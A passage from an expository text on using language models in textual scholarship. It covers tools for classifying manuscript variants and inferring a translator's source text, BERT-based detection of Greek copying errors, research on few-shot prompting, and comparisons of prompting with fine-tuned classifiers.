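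According to the documentation, editors should check the program's accuracy on every document, because accuracy depends on the text, the categories, the wording of the definitions and the model. The validation report gives accuracy, macro-averaged precision, recall and F1, and a confusion matrix, which is a table that compares the editor's labels with the model's and shows which categories the model mixes up. The matrix is useful because some mistakes are worse than others. Mistaking a spelling change for a minor word change will probably do little harm to the stemma, but mistaking many spelling changes for major ones will raise the estimated rate of major changes, so that real rewritings count for less than they should.

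The Rdgai documentation reports that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed best in a preliminary evaluation on an Arabic tradition. It gives no scores, so an editor cannot tell whether she would have to correct one label in fifty or one in five. The documentation also lists GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B as examples, and newer models have replaced all of them.

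The report also helps the editor improve her codebook. It lists every wrong label beside her own label and the model's justification. The program then sends the results to a language model, which suggests clearer definitions and points out apparent inconsistencies in the editor's labels. This helps her find gaps in the codebook, but once she revises it using these results, the same test set can no longer give an independent measure of accuracy.

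Suppose an editor has labelled 400 pairs. The program takes 200 as possible examples and tests the model on the other 200. The model makes 30 mistakes, an accuracy of 85 percent. The editor sees that 12 of the mistakes involve numerals, which her definitions do not mention. She adds a sentence about numerals and runs the test again, and the model makes 15 mistakes. Some of the improvement is probably real. But she wrote the sentence to fit these 200 pairs, so the new accuracy of 92.5 percent is probably higher than the model's accuracy on the thousands of unlabelled pairs. To get a fair estimate, she needs a separate held-out set, such as 100 pairs that she put aside at the start and did not look at while revising.

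Changing the expert labels carries a similar risk. If the editor reconsiders only the pairs where the model's label differs from hers, agreement rises each time she adopts the model's label, while the mistakes she shares with the model stay hidden. She can guard against this by also rechecking some of the pairs where the labels match, preferably without seeing either label.

She should also keep all the pairs from one place in the text on the same side of the split. If the pair A–B is among the examples, and the test includes A–C where C is only a different spelling of B, the examples nearly give the model the answer. The final test will then be easier than the real work, where most places are new.

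### Inferring the source behind a translation

A translation can also be evidence of the text it was made from. The Arabic Gospels from Sinai lack the words "Son of God" in the first verse of Mark, as do a few other manuscripts, so the translator's Greek copy probably lacked them too. Other differences are harder to detect through a translation. Greek manuscripts often vary between "Christ Jesus" and "Jesus Christ", but a translator may have used whichever order sounded natural instead of following the Greek.

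Turnbull's program VorlageLLM uses language models to decide which readings a translator's source text could have contained. (*Vorlage* is the German term for the copy from which a scribe or translator worked.) The model first finds the words in the translation that correspond to the Greek variant. The documentation gives an example from the opening of Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, where some Greek manuscripts have "Christ Jesus" and others "Jesus Christ". The prompt contains the Greek verse with the variant marked, the two readings, and the whole verse in translation. The model must copy out the corresponding words, in this case "Jesus Christ".

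The program next looks for evidence of how this translator usually worked. It turns each verse into a vector, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists, and measures how close two vectors a and b are by the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The program searches the translation for verses similar to the words it has just found, and the Greek for verses similar to each of the competing readings. The Greek verses contain variants, so the program stores every possible combination of readings. A verse with two readings at one place, two at another and three at a third has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 forms. The program then adds the similar verses to the prompt in both languages.

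These parallels can show whether the translation's word order is evidence of the order in the Greek. If the translator wrote "Jesus Christ" even in verses where every Greek manuscript has "Christ Jesus", the order in this verse is no evidence for either reading. If the translation elsewhere follows the Greek order closely, "Jesus Christ" here suggests that the translator's Greek copy had the same order. Parallels are less helpful when their own Greek text is in doubt, because nobody knows for certain which text the translator had in those verses.

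In the last step, the model selects every reading that could have been the source and writes a paragraph justifying its selection, citing the parallels. The program adds the translation to the list of witnesses for each selected reading and stores the justification beside it. The model can select more than one reading, whereas in Rdgai each change has a single label. A translation listed under both word orders is not evidence for one over the other.

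An editor can run several models and combine their answers by majority vote. The models vote on each reading separately, and a tie counts as a yes. If two of four models accept "Christ Jesus" and all four accept "Jesus Christ", the program lists the translation under both. This rule tends to record doubt, which is usually the safer mistake when the labels will be used to build a family tree. However, the program merges all the models' justifications into one note, so the note may include arguments for a reading that the vote rejected.

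The description of VorlageLLM reports no evaluation of its accuracy. A convincing test would need passages where specialists have independently decided which Greek readings a translation supports, including many where they decided that it supports no particular reading. The Bible is also a difficult text to test on, because a language model's training data probably includes its verses many times, in many languages. The model might pick the reading most common in that data rather than the one the translation supports.

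### Finding copying errors in Greek

In both of these tasks, the editor has competing readings to compare. But sometimes every surviving copy contains the same mistake, and the editor has to notice it without an alternative to compare. Cowen-Breen, Brooks and colleagues (2023) approached this problem in *Logion* using BERT, a type of language model that learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. They trained a BERT model on about 70 million words of premodern Greek, then trained it further on the works of Michael Psellos, an eleventh-century Byzantine author.

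The method covers each word in turn and asks the model how probable that word is in its context, and how probable the best alternative is among words that differ from it by no more than a letter or so. A later study by the same group writes the score as

score = P(best similar word | context) / P(word in the text | context)

If the word in the text has a probability of 0.001 and a word one letter away has a probability of 0.6, the score is 600, and the word is worth checking. Comparing the two probabilities keeps the method from flagging every rare word, since there is often no likelier word one letter away.

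One find was in a history by Psellos, where a modern edition printed a nonsensical phrase, roughly "and for indeed, he said, sun after clouds". The program flagged the word *de* and suggested joining it to the word before. The researchers checked the manuscript and found that it read *hēdu*, "sweet", so the phrase meant that sun after clouds is sweet. The modern editor had misread what the scribe correctly wrote. The correct word was only the model's third suggestion, with a probability of 0.05 percent, so it took a philologist to recognise it.

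To measure performance, Cowen-Breen and colleagues planted errors by changing one letter in each of 615 passages so that the result was still a word Psellos used. In 556 of the passages, the altered word got the most suspicious score. The same group tested several methods on real errors and found them harder to detect.

In *An Annotated Dataset of Errors in Premodern Greek*, Brooks, Haubold and colleagues (2024) had a specialist examine the 1,000 highest-scoring words from two-fifths of Psellos's works, which took more than 100 hours. The specialist found 42 errors made when printed texts went online, 114 made by modern editors or printers, and 61 probably made by scribes. He judged 546 words correct and was unsure about the other 237. For the test, the researchers replaced the uncertain words with 237 drawn at random, which they assumed were correct.

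Digital and print errors are easy to confirm against an earlier source, but identifying a scribal error takes an argument. In one sentence, the text has the article *to* where Psellos's usual grammar requires *tou*, and the specialist cited a parallel from one of Psellos's letters. The specialist later rechecked the manuscript and found the opposite mistake, *tou* for *to*, in the line above, so the scribe had apparently confused the two. None of the models had access to the manuscripts or to the specialist's reference works.

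Brooks and colleagues compared models trained on Greek with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they prompted with a few examples that included the specialist's comments. The GPT models rated each word from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to be an error. To compare such ratings with other kinds of score, the study used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of errors that a method catches against the share of correct words that it wrongly flags, for every possible cut-off. The area under it has a simple meaning:

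AUROC = P(error scores higher than correct word) + ½ P(tie)

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly picked error has a higher rating than a randomly picked correct word. If two errors get ratings of 5 and 2, and two correct words get 3 and 1, the error has the higher rating in three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random ratings give 0.5 on average, and perfect ones give 1.

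| Method | AUROC, all errors | Digital | Print | Scribal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA, trained on Greek | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| BERT, trained on Greek (best version) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4, few-shot | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 0.51 | – | – | – |

ELECTRA was not much better than chance at spotting scribal errors, although it is trained on a similar task, spotting words that another model has swapped into a text. The figures for the three types cannot be based on the same set of correct words as the overall figure. If they were, the overall figure would be their weighted average, which is 0.52 for GPT-4. The breakdown may have left out the random words, which should be easy to recognise as correct. If so, those words may account for much of GPT-4's small lead over chance.

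At a cut-off where each method wrongly flagged 10 percent of the correct words, ELECTRA caught 38 percent of the errors and GPT-4 caught 25 percent. On Psellos's million words, a 10 percent false alarm rate would mean checking about 100,000 correct words. The rate on ordinary text should be lower, since most of the correct words in the test were included because a BERT model had flagged them as suspicious. Still, the practical use of such scores is to rank words, so that a philologist can start with the most suspicious and stop when errors become too rare.

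The study also provides no evidence about errors that the original BERT model missed, because the selection excludes them. Psellos is a favourable case. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a volume on machine learning and his text, explains that his Greek is more disciplined than that of many other authors and that an unusually large amount of it survives.

The GPT scores are now of historical interest, because the GPT-4 version dates from November 2023 and later models may do much better. The task was also harder than the one in Rdgai, where the model gets the two readings and a written rule for sorting them, so a poor score at finding errors does not predict a poor score at classifying variants.

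Both GPT models also wrote explanations that seemed well reasoned but were wrong. GPT-3.5 gave its highest rating, 5 out of 5, to the word *saphes*, "clear". Its explanation was that the ending was masculine and the neuter noun beside it required *saphēs*. But *saphes* is the neuter form in both ancient and modern Greek, so the text was correct.

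## What examples in the prompt do, and where they stop helping

Editors often find it easier to point to cases of a category than to define it. Few-shot prompting lets them do that, since the examples change the probability of each label. Without examples, it favours the label y with the highest

P(y | instructions, x)

where x is the text to label. With k examples, it favours the label with the highest

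P(y | instructions, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₖ, yₖ, x)

where each xᵢ is an example text and yᵢ is its label.

Examples can convey the set of labels, the form of the answer, the kind of text to expect and the boundary between categories. Suppose an editor is sorting marginal notes in a Latin manuscript into corrections and glosses (explanations). Her prompt includes the word *ensis*, "sword", with the marginal note *gladius*, another word for "sword", and the label "gloss". The model can pick up from this that "gloss" is a possible answer, that a one-word answer is enough, and that the notes are short and in Latin. The example gives much less information about which notes count as glosses. Instructions could state everything except the boundary just as easily. If they already do, the examples have to help mainly by showing the boundary, which is what a few examples show least well.

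### Wrong labels and the order of examples

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that examples helped almost as much with random labels as with correct ones. They tested six language models, the largest of which was GPT-3, on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, with 16 examples in each prompt. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones from the same list of possible labels, scores usually fell by 5 points or less, and by 2.6 on average in classification.

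Other changes did more harm. In the standard set-up, using random English words as labels lowered performance by a further 5 to 16 points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by a further 3 to 16 points in most cases. Using more than eight examples improved performance little. Min and colleagues concluded that examples work mainly by showing the labels, the kind of text and the format.

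This is weaker evidence about scholarly categories than it seems. With two categories, about half of random labels are right by chance. When every label was wrong, one model, GPT-J, lost nearly 10 points in classification, although it still did better than with no examples. The tasks also used familiar categories, such as hate speech or the mood of a line of poetry. Models have seen such categories many times in training, so the examples only have to indicate which one is meant. But ordinary usage is no guide to an editor's private rule that a new verb root is a major change and a new tense is a minor one.

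Other early work found that examples could mislead a model in ways unrelated to their content. According to *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training text. With three positive examples followed by one negative, it labelled nearly 90 percent of the test items negative. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) reported in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* that changing only the order of the examples could move a result from close to the best then known to no better than guessing. An order that worked well for one model did not carry over to another.

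More recent models are less sensitive to the order of the examples, but it still affects their accuracy. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 nano and open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. For each task, they drew ten sets of examples and tried each set in ten orders on 500 test items. The standard deviation of accuracy was 2.0 percentage points when they reordered a set and 2.3 points when they changed the set. If the variation is roughly normal, the best and worst of ten orders will typically differ by about six points.

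A researcher can find a good order for the examples by testing several orders on labelled items outside the test set. In classification, Li and colleagues needed to try only 16 to 32 orders to get within 2 percent of the best accuracy. But they used 1,000 labelled items to compare the orders, and the method worked less well with fewer than about 250. An order that worked well on one set of mathematics problems was no better than average on another. Few philologists have 250 expert labels to spare for this, and those who do probably have better uses for them.

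### Larger models and longer prompts

Consistently reversed labels are a harder test than random ones, because they teach a different rule instead of only removing information from the examples. If every positive example is labelled "negative" and vice versa, a model that follows the examples perfectly will get every test item wrong by the ordinary meaning of the words. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that some large models did follow reversed labels, while small ones kept closer to the ordinary meaning. GPT-3 models were in between, with accuracy falling only to the level of guessing. Min and colleagues' result does not apply to every model, since some large models do use the link between text and label.

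Most people now use models trained to follow instructions. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that this training weakened the models' ability to follow reversed labels, and that further training on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored it.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models cannot learn reversed labels at all. On two collections of film reviews, about 52 percent of the answers matched the reversed labels, roughly what guessing would produce. The paper also emphasises that no answer matched both the reversed label and the true one, but this was inevitable because, with only two labels, the reversed label always differs from the true one.

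These experiments suggest choosing category names carefully. In the Arabic codebook for Rdgai, a change from "he killed" to "he fought" is "minor" because the root is the same. This rule conflicts with the ordinary meaning of "minor", and a few examples may not be enough to make a model follow the rule instead. A name such as "same root" would fit the rule better.

Later models can also read much longer prompts. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) used up to 80,000 tokens with a version of Llama 2. Performance kept rising beyond 2,000 examples and sometimes exceeded that of models fine-tuned on thousands of examples from the same dataset. Grouping examples by label strongly affected performance, so order still matters in long prompts.

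The levelling-off at eight examples was therefore not a general limit. The later results fit Min and colleagues' earlier suggestion that a few examples are enough to show the labels and format, and that more examples mainly help to teach which texts get which label.

In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) found that classification improved with more examples, while translation and reasoning showed no clear trend. They also separated tasks in which a model can do well by finding the most similar examples from tasks in which it has to combine information from all of them. The best of their 12 models still did well on the first kind with 64,000 tokens, but many models got much worse on the second at only 16,000. Learning an editor's convention from dozens of borderline decisions is probably a task of the second kind, although newer models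 may handle such tasks better.

### Experiments on historical material

Hiltmann, Dröge and colleagues (2025), in *NER4all or Context is All You Need*, asked GPT-4o to find the names of people, places and organisations in a 1921 Baedeker guide to Berlin. The test set was 25 random pages, which two people had annotated independently before settling their differences with a third opinion. The examples were random excerpts of 200 to 500 characters from other pages. These are the results with German instructions:

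| Examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Recall | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| F1 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Up to eight examples gave no gain, and 32 raised F1 by only 0.02. Scores varied widely between pages, with standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.10, and each smaller set was a single random draw from the 32, so the dip at four examples and part of the final rise may be chance. Recall rose more than F1 at 32 examples, and Hiltmann and colleagues point out that historians care most about recall because they can discard false positives afterwards. The 32 excerpts add up to about two pages of the book, so they did not take much work to annotate.

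Adding context to the prompt helped more. Bare instructions for annotating names gave an F1 of 0.81, and telling the model to act as an experienced linguist and expert in historical periods raised it to 0.85. Adding details about the guidebook gave 0.84, no further improvement. Those details did help once the prompt also had clear headings, repeated instructions and similar additions. F1 was then 0.81 without context, 0.84 with general context and 0.87 with specific context. It is fairly clear that historical context helps, but these results don't establish how specific it needs to be.

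In *Benchmarking Vision-Language and Multimodal Large Language Models*, Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza (2025) asked models to name the saint in a picture, choosing from ten. One prompt gave only the saints' names. Another added descriptions from Iconclass, a classification system for the subjects of artworks, which lists attributes such as Mary Magdalene's book and crown. A third gave the names with five example images. The table shows the percentage of correct labels on two of the three collections, ArtDL (1,864 images) and ICONCLASS (863 images).

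| Model | ArtDL: names | Descriptions | Five examples | ICONCLASS: names | Descriptions | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.0 | 87.5 | 86.5 | 75.3 | 75.4 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.5 | 85.0 | 84.6 | 55.7 | 59.6 | 55.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.2 | 87.0 | 84.7 | 77.2 | 77.8 | 78.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5 | 90.2 | 86.6 | 83.3 | 84.8 | 84.6 |

On the third collection, 718 paintings from Wikidata, all four models scored below 50 percent with every prompt. Across the three collections, examples raised accuracy in five of the 12 comparisons and lowered it in seven, with an average change of −0.5 points. Descriptions raised it in seven and lowered it in five, with an average change of +0.7. Both average changes are small, but the descriptions required no labelled images.

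Spinaci and colleagues provided example images for only five of the ten saints, those with the lowest accuracy in the names-only test. Using test results to choose the saints should have favoured the examples, yet accuracy still fell more often than it rose. They suggest that the models may have relied too heavily on a few visual features of the example images, but they did not test this.

Examples did more for part-of-speech tagging, the labelling of each word as a noun, verb and so on. Medieval spelling makes this difficult. In *From Traditional Taggers to LLMs*, Schöffel and Garces Arias (2026) tested models on an Occitan saint's life of about 45,000 words, a Catalan chronicle of about 59,000 and a French medical text of about 2,400. Their few-shot prompt added nine tagged words, some notes on spelling and a reminder to consider grammar. With it, the accuracy of Gemma 3, an open model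 with 12 billion parameters, rose from 62.5 to 69.4 percent on Occitan, from 72.5 to 79.5 on Catalan and from 82.5 to 84.8 on French. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, started higher and gained only 2.2 points on Occitan, 2.9 on Catalan and 0.5 on French.

The experiment does not separate the effect of the nine words from that of the other additions. Two earlier studies give some indication, because their richest prompts listed spelling variants but no tagged words. In *Unveiling Factors for Enhanced POS Tagging* (Schöffel, Garces Arias and colleagues, 2025), such a prompt, which the study nevertheless calls few-shot, raised Gemma 2's accuracy by an average of 1.2 points on three texts. In *Modern Models, Medieval Texts* (Schöffel, Wiedner and colleagues, 2025), Phi-4's accuracy on two Occitan texts fell from 75 to 73 percent and from 84 to 80 percent, while Qwen 2.5's rose from 66 to 72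 percent on one and stayed at 79 percent on the other. Notes on spelling alone therefore did not reliably improve accuracy. The tagged words may account for much of the larger gain in 2026, but the models and texts were not all the same.

The nine example words are also too few to illustrate all 17 tags, and cover only nouns, verbs, adjectives and one pronoun. Yet Phi-4's few-shot F1 on Occitan was 0.90 for prepositions and similar words, which had no example, and only 0.53 for pronouns, which had one. How hard a tag was to recognise evidently mattered more than whether it had an example. An example word without a sentence also cannot show how to tag a form such as *que*, which may be a pronoun or either of two kinds of conjunction depending on context.

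In *Transfer Learning for Named Entity Recognition of Classical Latin through LLM Prompting*, Chan (2026) tested whether adding three random example sentences to a prompt helped models find names and assign them to 11 categories. The prompts defined the categories both with and without the examples. On a sample of about 2,900 words with 86 names, the examples raised F1 from 0.772 to 0.785 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.804 to 0.844 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

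These gains come from a few decisions. Judging by the published precision and recall, Gemini labelled 73 names correctly with either prompt, while its wrong labels fell from 29 to 26. Claude's correct labels rose from 72 to 73, and its wrong ones fell from 20 to 13. The examples hardly helped the models find more names, but they may have made Claude less likely to label other words as names. Chan observes that models tend to mark too much, for instance by treating *gloria* ("glory") as a name because Gloria is one today.

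Chan used the few-shot prompts throughout the much larger official test of about 26,000 words, so its results cannot confirm that the examples helped. Both models did very well on it, with F1 scores of 0.895 and 0.908. The examples also came from a collection that covered only people, places and groups, so eight of the 11 categories could not have one.

None of the four studies compared different orders of the same examples. A change of one or two points is no larger than the variation Li and colleagues found from reordering alone, so many of the small gains and losses here may have little to do with what the examples contained. The seven-point gains on Occitan and Catalan are harder to explain by example order. They came from the weaker model on difficult spelling, where the basic prompt gave the least help.

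### What three examples leave open

The editor sorting marginal notes can show how much a few examples leave undecided. Suppose her prompt has these three:

| Word in the text | Note in the margin | Label |
|---|---|---|
| *regis*, "of the king" | *regni*, "of the kingdom" | Correction |
| *ensis*, "sword" | *gladius*, "sword" | Gloss |
| *Danubius*, "the Danube" | *fluvius*, "a river" | Gloss |

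The model now has to label the note *al. flumen* beside *amnis*, "river". *Flumen* also means "river", and *al.* is a scribe's abbreviation showing that the word appears in another copy. The note looks like a gloss, similar to the one on *ensis*, if glosses are notes that explain a word, but it is a correction if corrections are notes that offer different wording for the text. All three examples are consistent with both interpretations.

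Suppose only three yes-or-no properties matter: whether the note is spelled like the word, whether it means the same, and whether it has the mark *al.* These properties allow 2³ = 8 kinds of note. A codebook assigns one of two labels to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible codebooks. The three examples are of different kinds, so they fix three of the eight labels. The other five labels can each take either value, which leaves 2⁵ = 32 codebooks that fit all three examples.

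The editor can now add the written rule "Any note marked *al.* is a correction." This settles four of the five open kinds of note, including the note on *amnis*, and leaves only two possible codebooks. The last open kind is a note without *al.* that gives the same word in a different spelling, such as *michi* for *mihi*, "to me", and one more sentence would settle it. Adding a fourth example instead of the rule would strictly settle only one kind, although a model might well generalise from it.

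In practice a model does not treat all 32 codebooks as equally likely, because its training has given it expectations about words like "correction". Min and colleagues mention a theory that describes learning from examples as Bayesian inference. In that view,

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(examples | rule) × P(rule)

where P(rule) represents the model's expectations before it sees the examples. Suppose the usual idea of a gloss has a probability of 0.95 and the editor's rule has 0.05. Examples that fit both equally well leave the probabilities at 0.95 and 0.05, however many there are. An example on which the two rules disagree can change them a great deal. The editor should therefore choose cases where a reasonable reader would get the label wrong. Typical cases mostly confirm what the model already expects.

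Hiltmann and colleagues used written rules of this kind in the Baedeker prompt to deal with recurring errors. One rule was that restaurants are organisations even if the name looks like a person's, and another was that Greek gods count as people. The restaurant rule separates organisations from people, but it could cause mistakes with places because it leaves out an exception. The guidelines for human annotators count a restaurant as a place when the text is mainly concerned with where it is, as in directions.

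### The limits of a few examples

Rare categories are the hardest to illustrate. If one note in a hundred belongs to a category, the editor has to read about 1,000 notes to find ten examples, and she cannot also use those ten for testing. In the earlier example with 20 major word changes, the confidence interval for a recall of 0.70 was about 0.48 to 0.85. Putting half of those changes in the prompt would have widened it to about 0.40 to 0.89.

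Even the right number of examples for a rare category is unclear. If the prompt has equal numbers of examples for rare and common categories, a model with GPT-3's bias towards frequent labels may assign the rare label too often. If the examples follow the proportions in the manuscript, the rare category will hardly appear in the prompt. Rdgai's default of up to ten examples per category is closer to equal numbers.

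Common categories are difficult because a scholar's convention may depend on many small decisions. This was true of the marginal notes, which involved only three properties, and real codebooks involve more. Ten yes-or-no properties would produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of case, and ten examples would cover at most ten of them.

A model may also copy a superficial feature of the examples. If every gloss in the prompt is a single word and every correction is a phrase, the model may sort notes by length. An editor can test for this by replacing the labels in the examples with random ones, as Min and colleagues did, and comparing the scores on items outside the final test set. If the score stays the same, the examples probably convey only the format and the kind of text. She can also reorder the examples and see how many labels change.

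Finally, choosing examples by their test results makes a prompt look better than it is. Suppose ten sets of examples would each give 80 percent accuracy on the whole manuscript. On 100 test items, their scores will vary with a standard deviation of about 4 points. If the scores are independent, the best of the ten will average about 86 percent. The inflation is smaller in practice because the prompts tend to fail on the same items, and scoring the chosen prompt on held-out items removes it.

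### Definitions, similar examples or many examples

Clearer definitions are a sensible remedy to try first because they take the least work. They need no additional labels except for testing, and one sentence can cover cases that no example illustrates. In the saints experiment, definitions did slightly better than examples on average. But an editor can only write down a rule that she knows she is following. She may recognise a mocking gloss at once without being able to say what gives it away, and then examples may be the only way to convey the category.

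A second remedy is to choose different examples for each text by putting the labelled texts most similar to it in the prompt, much as VorlageLLM does with parallel verses. Chan proposes this for Latin as an improvement on random selection. It should work best when similar texts usually have the same label. Zou and colleagues' best models handled long prompts well on tasks of this kind.

However, notes with similar wording can need different labels. The nearest match for *al. flumen* beside *amnis* may well be *gladius* beside *ensis*, since each note is a synonym of the word beside it, but that example has the wrong label for this case. Retrieval also cannot supply examples that the collection lacks, and Chan's collection of 1.48 million labelled words had none for eight of the 11 categories. And the editor has to keep near-copies of the test items out of the collection, as with pairs of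 readings from the same place.

Prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples can cover far more borderline cases, and they depend less on the editor's choice of individual examples. Their main drawback is the expert time needed for labelling. At one minute per label, 2,000 examples take more than 33 hours, not counting labels for testing. Long prompts also require more processing. If each example is 40 tokens long, the prompt has 80,000 tokens, and labelling 10,000 variants one at a time means processing 800 million, unless the provider stores the repeated part. An editor who has 2,000 labels could also use them to train a classifier.

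## Prompting compared with training a classifier

A scholar with several hundred labelled texts can put some of them in a prompt or use them all to train a classifier. In most published comparisons, training on the task's own labels gives more accurate results. But training takes more of an expert's time and works badly when a category has only a few examples.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning often starts from BERT or its close relative RoBERTa. The model turns a text x into a list of numbers, h(x), and a new final layer turns that list into probabilities for the categories, in the same way that a language model computes probabilities for tokens. The program then compares the probabilities with the expert label and calculates a loss:

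loss = −ln P(expert label | x)

Suppose an editor has labelled a marginal note as a gloss and the model gives "gloss" a probability of 0.2. The loss is then 1.61. The program works out how a tiny change in each of the model's parameters would affect the loss, and adjusts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. When the probability reaches 0.6, the loss is 0.51. The program repeats this process across all the labelled texts, usually several times, and stops when results on a separate development set no longer improve.

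Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes both the final layer and the calculation of h(x), so the model can learn to separate the expert's categories without anyone stating the rule. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, give an example from a collection of hateful posts. The annotators used the label "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups and the supremacy of the writer's own group, which the name does not suggest. A prompted model applied the label according to its literal meaning and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators had given it to 150. A trained classifier can learn the annotators' usage from their labels.

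A trained classifier can learn incidental patterns in its training data. If one scribe wrote nearly all the corrections in the training set, the classifier may learn to recognise his spelling instead of the features that mark a correction.

Fine-tuning a large model in full takes a lot of memory, so researchers often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each large matrix of parameters W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

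W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while the two thin matrices, one with 32 columns and the other with 32 rows, contain about 262,000 in total.

### Ten tasks from cultural analytics

In 2024, Bamman and colleagues compared prompting with training on ten English-language datasets. They trained BERT, RoBERTa, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a linear model that uses only word counts. They prompted GPT-4o, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x22B with a description of each task and ten examples. The table gives the best result for each approach.

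| Task | Training texts | Categories | Best trained | Best prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folktale type | 328 | 70 | 0.616 | 0.838 |
| Machines presented as living | 197 | 2 | 0.843 | 0.869 |
| Genre of fiction | 1,250 | 5 | 0.741 | 0.724 |
| Stream of consciousness | 200 | 2 | 0.945 | 0.925 |
| Character's emotion | 276 | 8 | 0.402 | 0.373 |
| Narrative or other prose | 4,191 | 2 | 0.933 | 0.875 |
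| Strange new technology | 609 | 2 | 0.879 | 0.761 |
| Haiku or other poem | 368 | 2 | 0.992 | 0.813 |
| Recalled, imagined or retold story | 2,285 | 3 | 0.682 | 0.412 |
| Time passing in a scene | 589 | (a number) | 0.782 | 0.485 |

The figures are accuracies except in the last row, which gives Spearman's rank correlation for the task of estimating how much time passes within about 250 words of fiction. The correlation is 1 when the model puts the passages in the same order as the readers did. Picking the best model by its test score inflates the results for both prompting and training, but slightly more for training because the best trained model is picked from four.

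GPT-4o was the best prompted model and RoBERTa the best trained model on both folktales and the passage of time. GPT-4o scored higher than RoBERTa on folktales but lower on the passage of time. On recalled, imagined and retold stories, GPT-4o scored 0.408, where always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.405.

Bamman and colleagues attribute the pattern to how well established the concepts are. Prompted models did well on folktale types, genres, emotions, stream of consciousness and the animacy of objects, which are widely known concepts. Training labels seemed to matter for the strangeness, story-origin and time tasks, which researchers had largely defined for their own projects.

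Haiku and narrativity are in neither group, and haiku fits the explanation badly. It is a famous form, yet the best prompted model was 18 points behind. RoBERTa scored 0.986 and BERT only 0.782, a surprising gap between such similar models. Layout may explain the gap. RoBERTa and Llama 3 can detect line breaks, which BERT's standard software discards, so they may have learned how this collection prints its haiku. If so, the 0.99 is weak evidence of an ability to recognise haiku elsewhere.

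### Why folktales and fictional time came out differently

GPT-4o was probably trained on text about the folktale types, which come from an index that Antti Aarne began in 1910 and that Stith Thompson and Hans-Jörg Uther later expanded. *Large language models for folktale type automation based on motifs* (2025) describes the elements of type 510A, the Cinderella story, which include sorting grain, a lost shoe and a wedding. Many tales also appear online with their type numbers, and Bamman and colleagues found one just by searching for its opening words.

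Bamman and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o had memorised the texts by hiding the five least predictable words in each and asking the model to supply them. It got at least four right for 11.6 percent of the folktales, but was hardly any more likely to label those tales correctly (a correlation of 0.03). It did the same for 13.7 percent of the recalled and imagined stories, yet failed at classifying them. Memorising the texts therefore does not explain the result, but memorising the labels still might, since the test covers only the wording of the texts, as they acknowledge.

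GPT-4o also had information that the trained models lacked, because its prompt described all 70 types. More examples hardly helped, as its accuracy on the development set was 0.851 with one example and 0.854 with ten. When Bamman and colleagues replaced the type names with arbitrary numbers and asked GPT-4o what set the groups of tales apart, its answers did not properly distinguish them. Its success seems to have come from the descriptions and from what it already knew about the types. The descriptions alone were not enough, since Mixtral scored only 0.488.

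The trained models were unlikely to do well on this task. With 328 tales for 70 types, they had fewer than five examples per type on average. They also processed only the first 512 tokens of each text, which cut off the end of more than half the tales, since the median tale was 674 tokens long.

The advantage of training over prompting could plausibly depend on the number of training texts per category rather than on the familiarity of the task. Across the nine classification tasks, the rank correlation between that number and the advantage of training is 0.68. However, nine tasks are too few to settle the question, and the newly defined tasks also have many examples per category, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

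The kind of label also matters. The labels for recalled, imagined and retold stories record how each story came to be written rather than a reader's judgment, and the text may contain little evidence of its origin. The time task requires a number, and readers need conventions for reaching it, such as a rule on whether to count a remembered childhood.

A prompt can state some of those conventions. *Using GPT-4 to measure the passage of time in fiction* (Underwood 2023) used passages from the same labelling project. Underwood told GPT-4 to guess when a passage mentioned no time and to ignore references to the past in dialogue. He also asked for a summary and step-by-step reasoning, and included four worked examples. The model's estimates correlated with the readers' at 0.68, close to the readers' agreement with each other, 0.74. With only 121 passages, the 95 percent confidence interval runs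 from about 0.57 to 0.77. Underwood also correlated the logarithms of the durations instead of their ranks, so his result is not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 0.485. Asking for reasoning probably does not explain the difference by itself, since it did not help GPT-4o in Bamman and colleagues' development tests (0.489 with it, 0.508 without). In his instructions, Underwood may have given GPT-4 part of what RoBERTa had to learn from 589 labels.

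### Comparisons with models from 2026

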